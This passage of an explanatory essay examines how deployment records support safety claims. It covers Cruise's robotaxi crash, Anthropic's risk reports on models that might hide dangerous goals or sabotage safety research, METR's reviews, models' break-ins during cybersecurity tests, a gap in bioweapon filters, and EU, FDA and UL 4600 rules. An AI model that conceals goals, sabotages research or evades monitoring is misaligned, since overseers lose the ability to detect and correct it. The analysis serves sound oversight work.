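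A closed-track test with a dummy under the car might have revealed the fault in an afternoon. The right test is easy to name in hindsight, and nobody can try every rare sequence of events. But an assessor could reasonably have asked what the car does after it hits someone, because a company that drives in a city long enough will eventually have such a crash.

A crash count would also omit what made this case so serious, because it would include the one collision, which a human driver had started, but nothing the car did afterwards. No number of miles driven could have shown how openly Cruise would report a failure of this kind.

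### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic uses its models to write code and to help with safety research. It has to consider whether a model might act against its developers' intentions, for example by tampering with the results of that research. Since October 2025 the company has published reports that rate this risk:

| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
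| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The ratings are judgements. In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) explained that it did not understand the possible routes to harm well enough to agree on a precise probability. It also left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's own release, so that the same reasoning could apply to later models. This suits a document meant to inform release decisions, because evidence from a model's release isn't available when the developer is deciding whether to release it.

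Experience with earlier models takes the place of that evidence. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April report, sets out the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Earlier models were not good enough at concealment to hide dangerous goals reliably across a very large amount of use.
2. If any of them had consistently pursued such goals, people would have seen warning signs.
3. Nobody saw such signs after release.
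4. The company's way of building models therefore tends to produce models without such goals, and a new model built in a similar way probably lacks them too.

Ordinary work inside the company adds to this record. According to Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report*, staff used Opus 4.6 heavily before customers had access, much like the first step of a staged rollout. The pilot report had argued that a model as unreliable as Opus 4 would often fail visibly if it tried complex sabotage, so staff would notice. Anthropic knows less about how outside customers use its models.

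The argument rests mostly on the claim that earlier models couldn't hide dangerous goals. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has such goals. If a model with dangerous goals would have a 90% chance of revealing them during months of use, a clean record lowers the assessor's estimate to about 0.5%. If the chance of revealing them is only 10%, a clean record lowers the estimate to about 4.5%, even if it covers millions of conversations.

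The April report acknowledges that a model might misbehave only in ways that stay unnoticed for many months, in which case its apparent good behaviour would not be sufficient evidence. Anthropic considered this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6, partly because it would have expected to see intermediate failures first. It also gave the argument from earlier models less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than between previous releases. That is reasonable, but it means the record of earlier models is least useful when a new model is much more capable, which is also when the company most needs reassurance.

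Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* still includes experience with earlier models among its supporting claims. It also lists limitations, including that models may be better at concealment than the company believes and that their abilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

METR, an independent evaluator, has reviewed several of these reports and accepted more of their evidence than their reasoning. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear but called for more analysis in places. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical, concluding that the February report did not adequately support its rating of the risk from automated research as very low.

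METR reviewed the August report's section on misaligned behaviour. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, that review questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, though METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

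thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that Anthropic overlooked its models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosures prompted it to look, and asks why the company is confident it would notice sabotage. The comparison is imperfect, because the break-ins happened during tests, and Anthropic also monitors its staff's everyday use of the models. It still shows that a warning sign can go unread in a company's files for months.

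In its April report, Anthropic also acknowledged errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not think they posed a significant risk at the time, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

The August report disclosed a larger gap, this time in safeguards against people misusing models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access and that nobody had logged the affected exchanges for review.

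Anthropic later had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers deliberately made harmful requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Finding none in a sample of 30 doesn't rule out that nearly a tenth of the 378 were concerning. The review would also have missed any harmful conversations that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

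Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says that the discovery makes other unknown problems of the same kind more likely. It also revised its February rating for chemical and biological risk up to low, because the February report had not considered these platforms.

Anthropic raised the rating for misaligned behaviour to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to The Next Web. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty. An internal review by a Claude model reported that senior staff had disagreed about the decision. The review disclosed the model's conflict of interest and criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported.

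The change was justified even if no model had become more dangerous. The case for "very low" depended on serious misbehaviour being noticed, and the summer's discoveries made that less certain. The same clean record therefore supports a less favourable conclusion, by the reasoning in the 5% example.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Handling refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the retailer's agent.

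Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets developers test listed high-risk systems in real conditions before selling them. The developer needs a testing plan approved by a national authority, qualified people to oversee the test, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Participants must normally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. A test can last up to six months, with a possible extension of six more, but the article doesn't specify how many cases are enough to show that the system works.

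Article 72 requires developers to have a plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout the system's life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, but this doesn't cover failures that nobody notices. They must report within 15 days of becoming aware of an incident, or within ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

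The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The FDA often examines quantitative evidence before it lets a company sell a medical device. In the 2018 trial of the first autonomous system for diabetic eye disease, the researchers had preset targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the system correctly clears. The system achieved about 87% and 91%.

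The FDA's requirements are looser after a device is released. The agency can order a follow-up study of certain higher-risk devices, but it has no general rule on how many patients a company must monitor or how much accuracy a device may lose. In draft guidance from January 2025, it recommended that companies plan how to monitor performance. In September 2025 it asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use and detect when it declines, which suggests it had no settled method.

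The FDA also lets a company submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan lists future changes to the software and the tests each must pass. If the agency approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. The plan addresses the problem of new versions in advance, but only for changes the company foresaw.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that the product is safe enough, with evidence for each step. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the claims in the safety case and tracks those indicators in the field. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the corresponding claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

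For example, a robotaxi company might claim that its cars always stop for school buses with their stop arms out. A single violation would refute that claim. Similarly, if the retailer claimed that its agent never tries to open the customer file, one attempt would refute it. Field data can therefore expose a weak argument long before there are enough accidents to estimate a rate.

| Rule | Quantity it sets | What it leaves to the developer |
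|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 60 | A maximum duration of six months, extendable by six | The number of cases and the acceptable failure rate |
| AI Act, Article 72 | None | The monitoring plan |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reports | How to detect incidents |
| FDA | Accuracy targets in some trials before release | Most monitoring after release |
| UL 4600 | None | The indicators and their thresholds |

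None of these rules sets a minimum amount of failure-free use, whereas the older "proven in use" rules set one in hours of operation. A single minimum for every AI system would make little sense, because the acceptable failure rate depends on the use. Regulators could instead require developers to state the failure rate they consider acceptable and show that their deployment record is large enough to rule out a higher one. Without those figures, a plan can satisfy an inspector even if no one is sure what the data show.

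### The dispute over learning by release

OpenAI argued in 2023 that laboratory research can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse its systems, and that learning from real use is therefore essential to making them safe. Ziosi and colleagues lend some support to the premise, describing methods for anticipating misuse as immature, especially for systems whose abilities depend on how requests are worded, what tools the systems are connected to and what other software they interact with.

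Delaying deployment can also lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of RAND modelled the introduction of self-driving cars under many assumptions. Allowing the cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver nearly always saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, partly because the cars improved with use.

The model starts from the assumption that the cars are 10% safer than human drivers, which a regulator would struggle to establish. By the earlier RAND calculation, showing even a 20% reduction in deaths takes 11 billion miles of driving. If a regulator approved cars that turned out to be more dangerous than human drivers, the argument from lives saved would be an argument against the decision.

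The main objection to learning by release is that it puts people at risk without their consent. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but the pedestrian in San Francisco hadn't chosen to take part. The AI Act's consent rule wouldn't fully solve this, because it protects test participants, and nobody can ask everyone on a street for permission. The company also gains the data and revenue, while bystanders bear part of the risk.

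Both sides can accept that some failures appear only in the field, but they disagree about when this justifies exposing people to those failures. The silent trial in Toronto revealed that a kidney model had stopped working, without any child's treatment depending on its predictions. Developers should need a stronger reason to expose people to a fault if a silent trial, a simulation or a supervised pilot could reveal it.

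Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology, treats such releases as experiments on society. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he proposes 16 conditions for judging them. These require, among other things, that there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, that the organisers contain the risks and increase the scale gradually, and that they are able and willing to stop. He also asks for approval by democratically legitimate bodies, which can partly stand in for individual consent when bystanders are involved.

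The vote on Cruise came close to this kind of approval, since a public body held it after hearing the city's objections. But the commissioners could weigh only the information they had. Public approval is a weak substitute for consent if only the developer knows how often staff intervene or how the cars behave after a collision.

A cap on exposure limits the harm if the developer is wrong about the system's reliability. The cap should depend on how serious a failure would be and whether anyone can undo it, so the retailer can use much larger stages than a robotaxi company.

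A stopping rule sets in advance which results will end the trial. Suppose the retailer decides to halt a stage of 10,000 requests at the fourth wrong payment. If the agent meets the target of 1 in 10,000, the chance of a needless halt is about 2%. If its true rate is 1 in 1,000, the rule has a 99% chance of halting the stage, on average after about 4,000 requests. The rule depends on good monitoring. If the retailer notices only half of the wrong payments, the chance of halting at the higher error rate falls to about 73%.

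Setting the rule beforehand also spares a company from deciding whether to stop when its business is at stake and it is tempted to continue. After the crash on 2 October, Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for more than three weeks, until the DMV suspended its permits. Those permits could have required Cruise to stop immediately after any crash in which its car seriously injured someone, and to wait until outsiders had seen all the footage, even if Cruise might have thought this too strict for a crash that another driver started.

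Outside access to data lets people without a stake in the result check a developer's claims, but the value of that check depends on the terms of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the November review, METR received extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material.
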